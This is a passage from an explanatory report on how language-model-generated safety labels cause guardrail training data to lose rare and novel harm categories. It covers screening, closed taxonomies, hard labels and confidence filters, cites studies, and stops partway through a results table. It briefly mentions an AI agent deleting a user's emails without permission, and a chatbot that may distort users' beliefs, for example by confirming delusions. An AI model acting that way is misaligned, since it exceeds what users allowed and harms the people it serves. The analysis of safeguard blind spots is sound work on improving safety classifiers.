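# Loss of rare and novel harm categories when safety labels come from language models

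## How do language models come to supply harm labels, and what are rare and novel harms?

A guardrail is a classifier that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags harmful content. For example, it might catch a user's request for a phishing email before it reaches a chatbot, or catch the chatbot's reply before it reaches the user. Guardrails learn from examples with harm labels, which record whether a text or conversation is harmful and, often, which kind of harm it shows. The labeller picks the kind from a harm taxonomy, a list of harm categories with definitions. People used to do most of this labelling by hand, but developers now give much of it to language models. This change's effect on average accuracy may differ from its effect on harms that are rare or that nobody has listed yet.

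Taxonomies vary widely in length. ShieldGemma, a guardrail from Google, covers four categories. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a training dataset from Nvidia, has twelve main categories, such as violence, harassment, and suicide and self-harm, and nine finer ones, such as malware and fraud. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) merges the taxonomies of several older datasets into fifteen categories.

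### From taxonomy to trained guardrail

Developers usually write the taxonomy, collect or generate examples, label them, filter out the doubtful ones, then train the classifier and test it. Language models now play some part in every step.

People still write most of the taxonomies described here. Ghosh and colleagues started from categories that overlapped with those of OpenAI, Google, Meta and the industry body MLCommons. But models have begun to draft taxonomies as well.

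Examples are harder to get. Developers can take them from chat logs or from people who try to provoke a model on purpose, but many now have a model write them. Chatbots with safety training rarely produce harmful answers, so the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) used base models, which lack that training, to write unsafe responses. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and widely used guardrail project, generated harmful prompts for thirteen subcategories of harm. Only 1,888 of its 86,759 training items, about 2 percent, are prompts from logs of real conversations. *BARRED* (2026) goes further by having models write the examples for a custom policy and then debate whether each label is right.

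Developers divide the labelling between people and models in several ways. For Qwen3Guard, several Qwen models voted on each unlabelled item, and their safety labels had an F1 score above 0.9 against a human-labelled set. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed harms and false alarms. Mo and colleagues had three models from different companies label 32,460 conversations, accepted the label wherever all three agreed, and sent the other 12,327 to people. They call the result human-annotated, although models alone labelled 62 percent of the conversations. Ghosh and colleagues instead had twelve people label whole conversations first. Where the human vote was "unsafe", a jury of three models then decided whether the chatbot's response was harmful too.

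Filtering removes or corrects items whose labels look wrong, and it can remove uncommon cases along with mislabelled ones. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 label their generated items and recategorised those that did not match the intended label. They then asked people to label a sample of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the human vote on 92 percent of items for harmful prompts, but only 82 percent for harmful responses.

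Developers usually fine-tune a small language model on the finished training data. Human labels have lasted longest in testing. Three people labelled every item in the WildGuard test set, but the researchers also ran GPT-4 on the items and rechecked each one where its label differed from the human label. Human labels are an imperfect standard too, since the annotators of AEGIS2.0 agreed with one another about 74 percent of the time.

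### Why developers use models as labellers

The most obvious reason to use language models for harm labels is cost. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six models on 1,500 social-media videos. The reviewers cost $974, while the models cost between $25 and $459, and one of the two most accurate models cost $28. The reviewers did better, with an F1 of 0.98 against 0.86 to 0.91 for the models. That gap probably overstates the reviewers' advantage, because their score came from a senior colleague checking a sample of their own work, and the models are now well out of date.

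Another reason to use model labels is speed. In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey from Google, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) argue that moderators cannot label examples fast enough to keep up with new slang or coded hate speech, whereas a model can label raw data at scale or write examples of an emerging threat without weeks of manual work. They add that a few examples in the prompt can help a model with abuse categories for which training data is scarce. On this view, model labelling partly remedies the neglect of uncommon harms. They also cite an encouraging result from research on media bias, in which Horych (2025) had three models vote on 48,330 labels. Classifiers trained on those labels came close to, or beat, classifiers trained on expert labels.

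Labelling with models also spares people from viewing harmful material. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 moderators at one company for *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025). About a quarter showed moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had seen child sexual abuse material at work. Moderators who saw distressing content daily reported more distress and secondary trauma than those who saw it less often. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it cannot prove that the exposure caused the distress.

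The datasets have also become too large to label by hand. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists 10,500 training samples for ShieldGemma in 2024 and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard in 2026.

Social platforms are making the same move in day-to-day enforcement. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would take on more of this work over the next few years, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would cut back on outside moderation firms. Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reports that by late November staff were complaining to the *Guardian* that the systems misread nuance, particularly outside English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 percent more violations. The complaints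 and the test results could both be accurate, because common violations dominate an average over all violations. With fewer reviewers, developers will also have fewer human decisions to reuse as labels.

### One pipeline in numbers: DT-Guard

Many developers disclose little about their training data, so *TRACE* can list only "in-house data" for several guardrails. But *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a guardrail from the Chinese company Ant Group, gives counts for most stages.

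The data began as 1,918,565 samples from existing safety datasets, split almost evenly between user prompts and model responses. Their original labels followed different rules, so a large language model, GLM-5.1, relabelled every sample in a fixed format: a written chain of reasoning, followed by the intent (normal, risky or attack), a risk category from a list of nine, and a safety label of "safe", "unsafe" or "borderline".

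Next they compared the new safety label with the original and kept the samples where the two matched. Where the labels differed, they ran GLM-5.1 on the sample three more times. If all three runs supported changing the label, human experts either confirmed the change or discarded the sample. If the runs split two to one, the researchers labeled the sample "borderline". This stage left 1,121,574 samples, 58 percent of the original number. The researchers then removed more samples to reach a ratio of roughly 5.5 safe to 4 unsafe to 0.5 borderline, which left 811,897 samples, or 42 percent of the original number.

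The method performs well on F1, the usual measure. The finished guardrail has 4 billion parameters and averages 0.886 on ten sets of test prompts, compared with 0.852 for a Qwen3Guard model twice its size.

The comparison covers only the safety label. If GLM-5.1 files a discriminatory text under illegal activities, the error goes uncorrected and no expert sees the text as long as both safety labels are "unsafe". Liu and colleagues sampled by category to avoid losing sparse ones, such as politically sensitive content. But they had to use the categories GLM-5.1 had assigned, so the sampling did not protect items the model had misfiled. They also do not break down by category the 796,991 samples that dropped out during checking, so outsiders cannot tell whether uncommon harms were lost at a higher rate than common ones.

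### Rare harms, novel harms and how each goes missing

A rare harm has a name and a definition but makes up a very small share of the data. Animal abuse, a recognised category, is one example. Any labeller who reads a message asking how to poison a neighbour's dog without getting caught will probably see what is wrong with it, but a sample of ordinary chatbot traffic may contain hardly any messages like it.

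A novel harm is one that had no category and no labelled examples when developers made the labelling model and the taxonomy. Mo and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that is asked to help with someone's inbox and deletes emails without permission. Nothing in the text is hateful or violent, and the deletion may not fit the usual definitions of a cyberattack. Whether a harm is novel depends on the date, so this one stopped being novel for Mo and colleagues once they included breaches of agent rules in their taxonomy. Novelty also has little to do with frequency, since a new scam can reach millions of people in a week while no taxonomy has a category for it.

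Rare and novel harms can both be missing from a dataset because nobody collected examples of them. Ghosh and colleagues ran a topic analysis on the WildGuard data and found that child sexual abuse and suicide and self-harm were poorly represented. These are familiar harms with obvious names, so the cause was probably a shortage of text about them rather than a gap in the taxonomy. Generated data can also lack examples, because some models refuse to write certain kinds of harmful text.

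Other datasets contain the examples but with the wrong label. A labeller might mark the dog-poisoning message as harmless, or as a question about pest control. This loss is harder to notice because the message is still in the dataset and the total does not change. Labellers can also err towards "harmful". Kath and colleagues cite work by Zhang (2025) in which some models, such as Flan-T5, gave too few abusive labels, while other, safety-tuned models, such as GPT-3.5, gave too many.

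The remaining possibility is that no category exists for the harm. Much labelling is closed-set, meaning that every item must get a label from a fixed list. A labeller who sees the deleted emails then has to choose between a category that does not fit and "safe". Ghosh and colleagues let their annotators choose "Other" and describe the hazard in their own words, and the nine finer categories of AEGIS2.0 came from those descriptions. Neither more data nor more careful use of the original list would have produced them.

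### Recall, precision and macro-F1

Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that a labeller or classifier marks as harmful. Precision is the share of cases it marks as harmful that truly are. Both can also be calculated for a single category, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all the classes, so a class with ten examples counts as much as one with nine hundred.

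Suppose a model labels 1,000 messages, of which 900 are harmless, 90 are harassment and 10 concern cruelty to animals. It mistakes 10 harmless messages for harassment, and it marks 9 cases of harassment and 8 of cruelty as harmless.

| Class | Messages | Times the model used the label | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 900 | 907 | 890 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
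| Harassment | 90 | 91 | 81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Animal cruelty | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The model labels 973 of 1,000 messages correctly, or 97.3 percent, but misses four in five cases of cruelty. Its macro-F1 is 0.74. If it also missed the two cruelty cases it caught, accuracy would fall only to 97.1 percent, while macro-F1 would fall to 0.63. Precision alone would not reveal the missed cases, because every cruelty label in the table is correct.

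Real labellers show the same split between precision and recall. In the video study by Levi and colleagues, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.64 on death, injury and military conflict, so its flags were nearly always right but it missed more than a third of the videos it should have flagged.

Mo and colleagues report macro-F1 alongside micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all categories and so mostly reflects performance on the large ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, used as released, scored 80 out of 100 on F1 for spotting unsafe conversations, but only 38 on micro-F1 and 27 on macro-F1 for naming the category. Much of that shortfall must come from the unfamiliar taxonomy, because the same model scored 72 and 71 after fine-tuning on the new categories. The gap between micro-F1 and macro-F1 was wider on two datasets that Mo and colleagues had kept out of training, where a fine-tuned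 Llama Guard 3, Meta's guardrail, scored 46 and 29.

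## At which steps does a rare harm drop out of a model-labelled dataset?

A rare harm can drop out of a dataset before the model labels it, during labelling, or afterwards, when developers discard labels that look doubtful. The losses compound, so a harm can disappear even if no single step loses many cases. Developers have good reasons for most of these steps, chiefly lower cost and cleaner data, and the steps lose a much smaller share of common harms.

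### Screening before labelling

Running a large model over every conversation is expensive, so developers may use a cheaper model to pick out the conversations that look relevant and run the labelling model only on those.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a screen loses. The study looked for conversations in which the chatbot Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. It started with 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, passed 110,233 of them, about 7 percent, to the larger Claude Opus 4.5, which rated how severe the problem was.

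To test the screen, the researchers ran both models on 5,000 conversations from user feedback. Haiku screened out 78 percent of all the conversations, but only 12 percent of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one measure. That loss is reasonable in a study of how common a problem is. But the 12 percent covers only cases that Opus detected, so it leaves out any harm that both models missed.

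A screen also protects only the harms it is designed to detect. A message about poisoning a neighbour's dog has little to do with distorted beliefs, so this screen would probably drop it more than nine times in ten, as it would any other conversation. This doesn't affect the question Sharma and colleagues were asking, but it would matter if someone later reused the screened conversations as a general sample of harmful ones.

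Checks by people can have the same gap. Sharma and colleagues had a person rate 50 conversations. They chose these by the severity that an early version of their classifiers had predicted, with extra cases from the severe end. Such a sample is good for finding false alarms but much weaker for finding missed harms, because those are among the huge number of conversations that the classifiers rated as harmless, and the sample can include only a few of these.

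### The labelling model's own idea of harm

Conversations that pass the screen go to the labelling model with a prompt that defines the harm. But the model has learned in training what a word like "toxic" usually means, and that meaning can override the definition in the prompt.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models on five datasets of toxic or hateful text from social media, gaming chat, news comments and a forum. Each dataset has its own definition of toxic or hateful text. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), they explain that "you are awful at this" may count as toxic in a game, where the definition covers disruptive behaviour, but may not count as hate speech, because it does not target a protected group.

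The models first labelled each text given only the name of the concept, then labelled it again with more information, such as a definition, four labelled examples or both. This extra information corrected only 34.8 percent of the initial errors, and 20.8 percent of those where the model had stated more than 90 percent confidence in its wrong answer. The researchers also added examples, the dataset's definition and a request to reconsider over three turns, which corrected 18.7 percent of errors by the end.

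When Casanova and colleagues replaced a dataset's definition of hate speech with one from another dataset, the models marked too few texts under narrow definitions, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and too many under broad ones, by up to 13 points. Yet their average stated confidence stayed between 85 and 91 percent and was highest under one of the narrow definitions. A developer whose definition accidentally leaves out part of a harm would therefore get no warning from the confidence scores.

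One of the mismatched definitions produced slightly more accurate labels than the correct one (82.6 percent against 82.0 percent). The models may have relied partly on their own concept, which the mismatched definition happened to fit better. Or the people who labelled the dataset may not have followed its official definition closely.

The researchers measured the mismatch directly by asking each model to explain the concept in its own words and comparing the explanation with the dataset's definition. On a given dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to label more accurately (correlation 0.41 across 54 model-dataset pairs). Memorising the dataset's texts was not associated with higher accuracy.

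The worry with rare harms is that a model's idea of harm comes mostly from common ones. Casanova and colleagues suggest that a model may lean towards the majority's reading of a concept, but they tested only yes-or-no decisions about toxicity and a few other concepts, not rare categories. Some of the persistent errors may also be texts that the dataset itself labels wrongly.

It is unclear whether stronger models have less of this problem. *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge* (2024), a study of emotion labels, found that larger models' labels stayed closer to their priors. Casanova and colleagues found no consistent relationship with model size. Prompting corrected 44 percent of errors for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, 28 percent for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 38 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which is much larger than either. All of these models are well behind current ones.

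### Closed lists and fallback labels

A model cannot label a harm correctly if the right category is not on the list, however capable the model is. Without a category for harm to animals, it might label the dog-poisoning message as violence, which at least records that the message is harmful, or as "safe".

In principle, the labeller could answer that no category on the list fits. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) tested whether models do this. GPT-4 had to assign one of 77 possible intents to each of 1,000 questions from bank customers. When the right intent was on the list, it chose correctly 69 percent of the time. The researchers then deleted the right intent and added "none-of-them" as an option, which GPT-4 chose in under 2 percent of cases. When they put the option in the instructions instead, GPT-4 chose it in 6 percent of cases.

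The bank questions were a hard test because all 77 intents came from one field, so with the correct one removed, some of the others were probably close enough to look right. On simple reading questions with four options, GPT-4 noticed about 80 percent of the time that the correct answer was missing when it had either kind of hint. A harm taxonomy with many overlapping categories is probably more like the list of bank intents.

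GPT-4 is also an old model, but *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar weakness in newer but small models that read images. In one test on pictures of birds and dogs, the correct species or breed was missing from the answer options, so "none of the above" was the correct choice. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it for 3 to 4 percent of the pictures, and InternVL 2.5-8B chose it for 18 percent of the birds and 34 percent of the dogs. Neither study shows how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

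A list can include a catch-all category, such as "Others" among the nine risk types in DT-Guard. This keeps an unlisted harm in the data if the labeller uses the category, but it also groups the dog-poisoning message with every other unlisted harm.

Instructions for doubtful cases can hide a rare harm. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. For highly ambiguous comments, the guidelines prescribed the fallback labels "Other", "Neutral", "No" and "No", in that order. A rule like this makes labels more consistent, but it also marks every doubtful comment as not hateful. Hateful comments that depend on slang or context are more ambiguous than plain insults, so they are more likely to be labelled "No".

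Human annotators worked under the same rule, but on a shared set of 500 comments they marked 46 as hateful, while the four models marked between 9 and 26, so the rule alone cannot explain the gap. The models may have been uncertain more often than the people were. Their prompt also included an instruction to prioritise neutral labels where appropriate, which is not in the general guidelines. Pramanik and colleagues leave labelling with an "uncertain" option to future work, so their results do not separate the effect of the instructions from the models' own tendency to avoid the hateful label.

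A fallback label does less damage when it records uncertainty. The "borderline" label that Liu and colleagues used in DT-Guard does this, and 44,763 borderline samples stayed in the final training data, where someone could later search them for rare harms. A "No" label doesn't distinguish confident judgements from guesses, so it can't guide such a search.

### From a probability to a single label

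Cases also disappear when a developer turns a model's uncertainty into one definite label, called a hard label. Suppose a model reads 100 similar messages and correctly judges each to be 30 percent likely to be harmful, so about 30 of them are harmful.

If the developer takes the most likely label for each message, all 100 are labelled "harmless", because that label has a probability of 70 percent and the harm label only 30 percent. The dataset then has no harm labels for this group. If the developer instead draws each label at random according to the model's probabilities, the expected number of harm labels is 100 × 0.3 = 30, and the actual number would usually fall between 21 and 39.

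Random draws restore the number of harm labels, but only about 9 of the 30 labels (30 percent) would fall on harmful messages. The table compares the two methods with a third, in which the developer marks as harmful every message that has at least a 25 percent chance of harm.

| Method | Harm labels | Correct harm labels | Harmful messages missed | Labels correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the likeliest label | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
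| Draw the label at random | 30 | 9 | 21 | 58 |
| Mark anything at 25 percent or more | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Choosing the most likely label gives the highest accuracy. That is a good reason to use it, but it also means that accuracy does not reveal the loss. Keeping the probability is often better. A developer can train a classifier to predict 0.3 for these messages, or send all 100 to human reviewers, who would have a good chance of finding the 30 harmful ones.

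Long lists of categories can make the problem worse. Suppose a model gives a message a 40 percent chance of being harmless, 35 percent of being animal cruelty and 25 percent of being violence. The total chance of harm is 60 percent, but the most likely single label is "harmless". Asking first whether the message is harmful, and only then which kind of harm it shows, would avoid this error.

Hard labels can be skewed even when no class is rare. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) used language models to label several datasets whose true classes were equally large. The labels stayed nearly even on film reviews and news topics, but on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Yahoo questions, the most common label appeared about twice as often as the least common. The study's training method, which gives less weight to labels that seem wrong, still performed well, so skewed labels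 do not necessarily produce a skewed classifier.

### Filters that remove doubtful labels

After labelling, developers often discard the items whose labels they trust least. *AutoMalDesc* (2025), which used language models to label computer scripts for malware, set its cut-off at 90 percent confidence and kept at least 86 percent of the labels. Stricter cut-offs would have removed up to about 35 percent of the samples.

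A loss of that size would do little harm if spread evenly, but small classes can lose more. *DialogGraph-LLM* (2025), which describes a system that recognises speakers' intentions in recorded dialogue, notes that minority classes rarely pass a fixed high threshold, so the system sets a lower threshold for rarer classes. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that tools for finding wrong labels can mistake examples from small classes for errors. Calibration, which adjusts a model's confidence to match how often it is right, helped the tools distinguish these examples from actual errors.

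The confidence that a chatbot states in words may behave differently. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured what share of the products that models recommended existed in the shop's catalogue. On Amazon data, the share fell from 52 to 28 percent for a Mistral model as the users' target items became less popular, while the model's average confidence hardly changed. Discarding the least confident tenth of recommendations lowered the error rate by well under one percentage point. If harm labels behave the same way, a filter on stated confidence would remove rare harms at about the same rate as other examples, but it would leave their wrong labels in place. A dog-poisoning message labelled "harmless" would then teach the classifier that such messages are harmless.

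Other filters compare an item's label with the judgments of several models. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes one that treats safe and unsafe labels differently. It drops an item labelled unsafe unless the judging models also classify it as unsafe, but it drops an item labelled safe only if the judges disagree with confidence above a threshold. This may suit generated data, where some supposedly harmful examples are harmless. But when the judges have low confidence, the filter can remove an item correctly labelled unsafe and keep one mistakenly labelled safe.

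The filter in DT-Guard can discard a rare harm even after a human expert has recognised it. When GLM-5.1 keeps labelling an unsafe message safe in its three extra runs and the expert disagrees, the pipeline removes the message instead of restoring the original label. Some of these messages may be unsuitable for other reasons, but others would be examples of harms that GLM-5.1 consistently misses, which would be especially valuable for training.

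Harms that GLM-5.1 recognises some of the time are more likely to stay in the dataset. If it labels a harmful message safe in 70 percent of runs, and the runs are independent, three runs will disagree 63 percent of the time and the message will be kept as "borderline". Liu and colleagues also give their guardrail extra training on samples that it gets wrong in all three of its own test runs. This is a sensible way to treat hard cases, but it can only help with those that the earlier filter kept.

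### An illustration with a million conversations

The figures below are invented to show how modest losses add up. A dataset starts with 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 show a rare harm and 10,000 show a common one. Each percentage is the share of remaining cases that pass that step with the correct label.

| Step | Rare harm: share passing | Rare cases left | Common harm: share passing | Common cases left | Common cases per rare case |
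|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 100 | – | 10,000 | 100 |
| Screening | 80% | 80 | 95% | 9,500 | 119 |
| Labelling | 40% | 32 | 90% | 8,550 | 267 |
| Filtering | 50% | 16 | 90% | 7,695 | 481 |

The pipeline keeps 77 percent of the common harm's cases but only 16 percent of the rare harm's, so the ratio of common to rare cases rises from 100:1 to about 481:1. Yet it keeps 7,711 of the 10,100 harmful conversations overall, or 76 percent, which is almost the same as the rate for the common harm alone.

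Improving one step recovers only some of the lost cases. If the labelling model caught every rare case that reached it, the final number would be 40, because screening and filtering would still remove the other 60. The 16 that remain in the original example are probably the most obvious cases, since those are the easiest for each model to recognise. If the developer sets aside a fifth of them for testing, the test set will have about three examples of the harm, far too few to measure recall.

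Mistaken harm labels add to the problem. The other 989,900 conversations are benign. If the pipeline wrongly marks 0.1 percent of them as harmful, it produces about 990 mistaken labels, or roughly 62 for every correctly labelled rare case. If a tenth of these mistakes landed in the rare category, it would hold 115 conversations, only 16 of them correctly labelled. A reviewer looking through the category might reasonably conclude that it was mostly noise and delete it.

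Multiplying the percentages is correct here because each one applies only to the cases that passed the step before. Someone who measured each step separately, on a fresh sample of rare harms, could not multiply the results, because the same subtle cases might fail at every step. With these percentages, if every case that failed screening or filtering also failed labelling, 40 cases would survive instead of 16.

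### Which losses human annotators share

Human annotation needs screening at least as much as model labelling does, since few developers could pay people to read a million conversations. If developers use a keyword search or a small model to select what people read, even careful annotators cannot recover the cases it leaves out.

People also have trouble with closed lists, although how much depends on the task. On the simple reading questions in *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed*, people noticed that the answer was missing 93 to 97 percent of the time. But *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), which tested 28 language models, reports similar patterns in how people and models handle "none of the above". A person who notices that no category fits can report it only if the form allows this, as the AEGIS2.0 form did. Most labelling forms could offer a model the same choice.

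Prior ideas affect human annotators too. Casanova and colleagues point out that two annotators with the same definition may read it differently because of their backgrounds. Members of a varied team will therefore make different mistakes, and some may catch what others miss, whereas a single labelling model applies much the same reading to the whole dataset. The team loses this advantage when all its members share a blind spot, such as slang that none of them knows.

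Human-labelled datasets also lose some cases when opinions are turned into hard labels. If each annotator has an independent 30 percent chance of marking any one of the same 100 messages as harmful, then with one annotator per message, about 30 messages get a harm label. With three annotators and a majority vote, about 22 do, and if all three must mark a message as harmful, only about 3 do. A large enough panel would produce almost no harm labels, as would a model that always gives its most likely answer.

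Sometimes people miss a harm because they have no example of it. Sharma and colleagues built a classifier for cases where Claude had actually distorted a user's value judgements, rather than cases where it might have, but they could not find a confirmed example to test it on.

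## What happens to minority classes when model labels replace human ones?

A minority class has fewer examples than another class in the same dataset, so it can still be common. Some experiments compare model and human labels on the same texts, or train classifiers on each and test them against human labels, and their results conflict. In a Bengali dataset, people labelled comments hateful more than three times as often as four models did on average. In a German dataset, classifiers trained on a model's labels usually recognised the minority class better than classifiers trained on human labels.

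### Four models and 500 Bengali comments

The largest reported loss comes from MultiSoc-4D, which told its model labellers to answer "No" when in doubt, so its results describe models instructed to be cautious. Pramanik and colleagues split about 58,000 comments among four models and had all four label a shared fifth of the data. People labelled 500 comments.

The table shows how many of the 500 comments each labeller put in four of the classes.

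| Labeller | Hateful | Sarcastic | Topic: technology | Topic: "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46 | 35 | 20 | 291 |
| Claude | 26 | 33 | 25 | 169 |
| ChatGPT | 9 | 12 | 2 | 427 |
| Gemini | 11 | 2 | 4 | 390 |
| Grok | 10 | 7 | 2 | 441 |

Pramanik and colleagues report that the models missed 79 percent of the hateful comments. They calculated this by comparing totals rather than checking each comment. They report that the models marked an average of 1.85 percent of the 500 comments as hateful, or 9.25 comments, while people marked 46, a shortfall of 79.9 percent. However, the counts in their table average 14 comments, or 2.8 percent, which makes the shortfall 70 percent.

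The totals set a minimum for the share of hateful comments each model missed. ChatGPT marked nine comments as hateful, so it found at most nine of the 46 that people found and missed at least 80 percent. The minimum is 78 percent for Grok, 76 percent for Gemini and 43 percent for Claude. If a model marked some comments that people considered harmless, it missed even more of the hateful ones. Three of the four models therefore missed most of what people found. Across all 58,000 comments, the models marked 4.6 percent as hateful, but the size of the loss there is less certain because people labelled only the 500.

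Small topic categories shrank too. People filed 20 comments under technology, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each filed between two and four there and put many more in "Other" than people did. Claude did the reverse, filing 25 comments under technology and far fewer in "Other" than people did. All four models had the same instructions, so the choice of model affected the results.

The four models agreed about sarcasm no more than chance would predict. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was −0.001 on the fifth of the data that all four labelled. Yet all four answered "No" for about 96 percent of those comments, because "Yes" was so rare. If four labellers each labelled a random 1 percent of comments sarcastic, all four would still answer "No" 96 percent of the time (0.99 to the fourth power). A developer who looked only at raw agreement would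 think these labels were excellent. Agreement on hatefulness was better, with a kappa of about 0.39.

The way the models received the comments may also have contributed. The prompt supplied a spreadsheet file and asked for a labelled file in return. A chatbot given thousands of rows at once may skim them or write code that searches for keywords, and either shortcut would miss sarcasm and indirect hate in particular. The same models might not do as badly if they labelled one comment at a time.

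Pramanik and colleagues then trained more than 40 classifiers on the model labels. The best one for hatefulness, BanglaBERT, reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 against model labels but only 0.48 on the 500 comments with human labels. A classifier that labelled every comment "No" would also score 0.48. But BanglaBERT did no better on those 500 comments when the researchers scored it against Claude's labels, and they had no classifier trained on human labels to compare it with. Hateful comments may have been too rare in the training data for BanglaBERT to learn to detect them, whoever labelled them.

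### Classifiers trained on labels from small models

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, made the comparison that MultiSoc-4D lacks. For each of four datasets with trusted "gold" labels, they trained the same small classifier, RoBERTa, separately on the gold labels, on labels from Qwen2.5 3B and on labels from Qwen2.5 7B. They used at most 5,000 training texts and repeated each run five times. The table gives the average macro-F1 out of 100, always measured against gold labels.

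| Dataset | Gold labels | Qwen2.5 3B labels | Qwen2.5 7B labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 93.82 | 93.31 | 92.94 |
| Products: four categories | 96.23 | 66.62 | 92.88 |
| Party manifestos: past, present or future | 79.38 | 41.91 | 60.62 |
| Tweets: hate speech, offensive or neither | 75.24 | 65.18 | 56.53 |

Model labels barely reduced performance on the film reviews, where the two classes are equally large and the task is easy. Most of the tweets are offensive without being hate speech, so the classes are very unbalanced. With the 7B model's labels, accuracy on the tweets fell from 91 to 84 percent, but macro-F1 fell by almost 19 points, which suggests that performance fell most on the small classes. Lu and Smith also read the errors and found that both Qwen and the classifiers trained on its labels consistently did worse on minority classes.

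The larger labelling model did better than the smaller one on products and manifestos but worse on tweets. Its tweet scores also varied a lot from run to run, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

Classifiers trained on model labels were also less consistent. With gold labels, the classifier gave the same answer in all five runs for 88.5 percent of the test tweets. This fell to 47 percent with the 3B model's labels and 77 percent with the 7B model's labels. One training run might therefore produce a classifier that catches a particular hateful tweet, while the next produces one that misses it.

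### The error that more data cannot remove

Lu and Smith explain these results by splitting a classifier's error into two parts. Let P be the true probability of each label for a given text, P_S the probability under the labelling model (S stands for "synthetic"), and P̂ the probability that the trained classifier learns. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL(A‖B), measures how far distribution B is from distribution A, and is zero when they are identical. The expected error is then approximately

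E[KL(P‖P̂)] ≈ KL(P‖P_S) + E[KL(P_S‖P̂)]

The first term is the distance between the truth and the labelling model. It stays the same however many texts the model labels. The second is estimation error, which comes from training the classifier on a limited number of labels and shrinks as the dataset grows.

Suppose that 30 percent of the messages containing some coded insult are hateful, but the labelling model marks only 5 percent of them as hateful. A classifier trained on 100 of these labelled messages might learn a rate of 2 or 8 percent. With a million, it would learn a rate very close to 5 percent, and nothing in the data would move it towards 30. This fits Lu and Smith's report that classifiers trained on model labels stop improving earlier than those trained on gold labels.

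The formula is only approximate, because it assumes that the trained classifiers reproduce the labelling model on average. It also doesn't distinguish random mistakes from systematic ones, which matters a great deal for small classes. Suppose 90 percent of a certain kind of message are hateful and the labelling model flips one label in five at random. Then 74 percent of the labels are still "hateful", and a classifier that learns this will make the right decision. A class disappears when the model makes the same mistake on most texts of the same kind.

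Rare harms also add very little to the total error. In the coded insult example, the first term is about 0.32 for those messages. If they are one in 10,000 messages, they add only 0.00003 to the average error. So we can learn almost nothing about a rare harm from the total error or from accuracy.

Lu and Smith tried two ways of finding doubtful labels from the 7B model and replacing them with gold ones. In the first, they ranked texts by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over several labels, and replaced the labels of the most uncertain 5 or 25 percent. This raised macro-F1 on the tweets only from 56.53 to 61.42. In the second, they prompted the model several times with different examples and replaced the label wherever its answer changed. This raised the score to 74.05, close to the 75.24 achieved with gold labels.

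A change in the model's answer when it labeled the same text again was a much better sign of a harmful mistake than an uncertain probability. Checking for these changes costs more, because the model has to label each text several times and people have to label every text on which its answers differ. It also misses any mistake the model makes every time.

Both labelling models were small even when Lu and Smith ran the tests. They acknowledge that better models could make their findings less relevant.

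### GPT-5.2 and crowdworkers on German comments

A much stronger labelling model gave a very different result. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) tried to identify comments hostile to immigrants on the TikTok accounts of six German political parties. They first used a Llama model to narrow 277,902 comments to 25,974 that mentioned immigration or a related subject. GPT-5.2 labelled all of these, one comment per request, and six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of them.

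The human training data used one worker's label for each of 3,800 comments. Three to six workers labelled each of the other 1,200, and their majority vote was the standard for development and testing. The researchers trained four kinds of small language model ten times on each set of labels. Each cell in the table gives macro-F1, then F1 for the hostile class alone.

| Classifier | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels |
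|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 / 0.603 | 0.736 / 0.609 | 0.718 / 0.560 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 / 0.573 | 0.760 / 0.635 | 0.771 / 0.656 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 / 0.599 | 0.736 / 0.610 | 0.759 / 0.638 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 / 0.594 | 0.724 / 0.596 | 0.752 / 0.621 |

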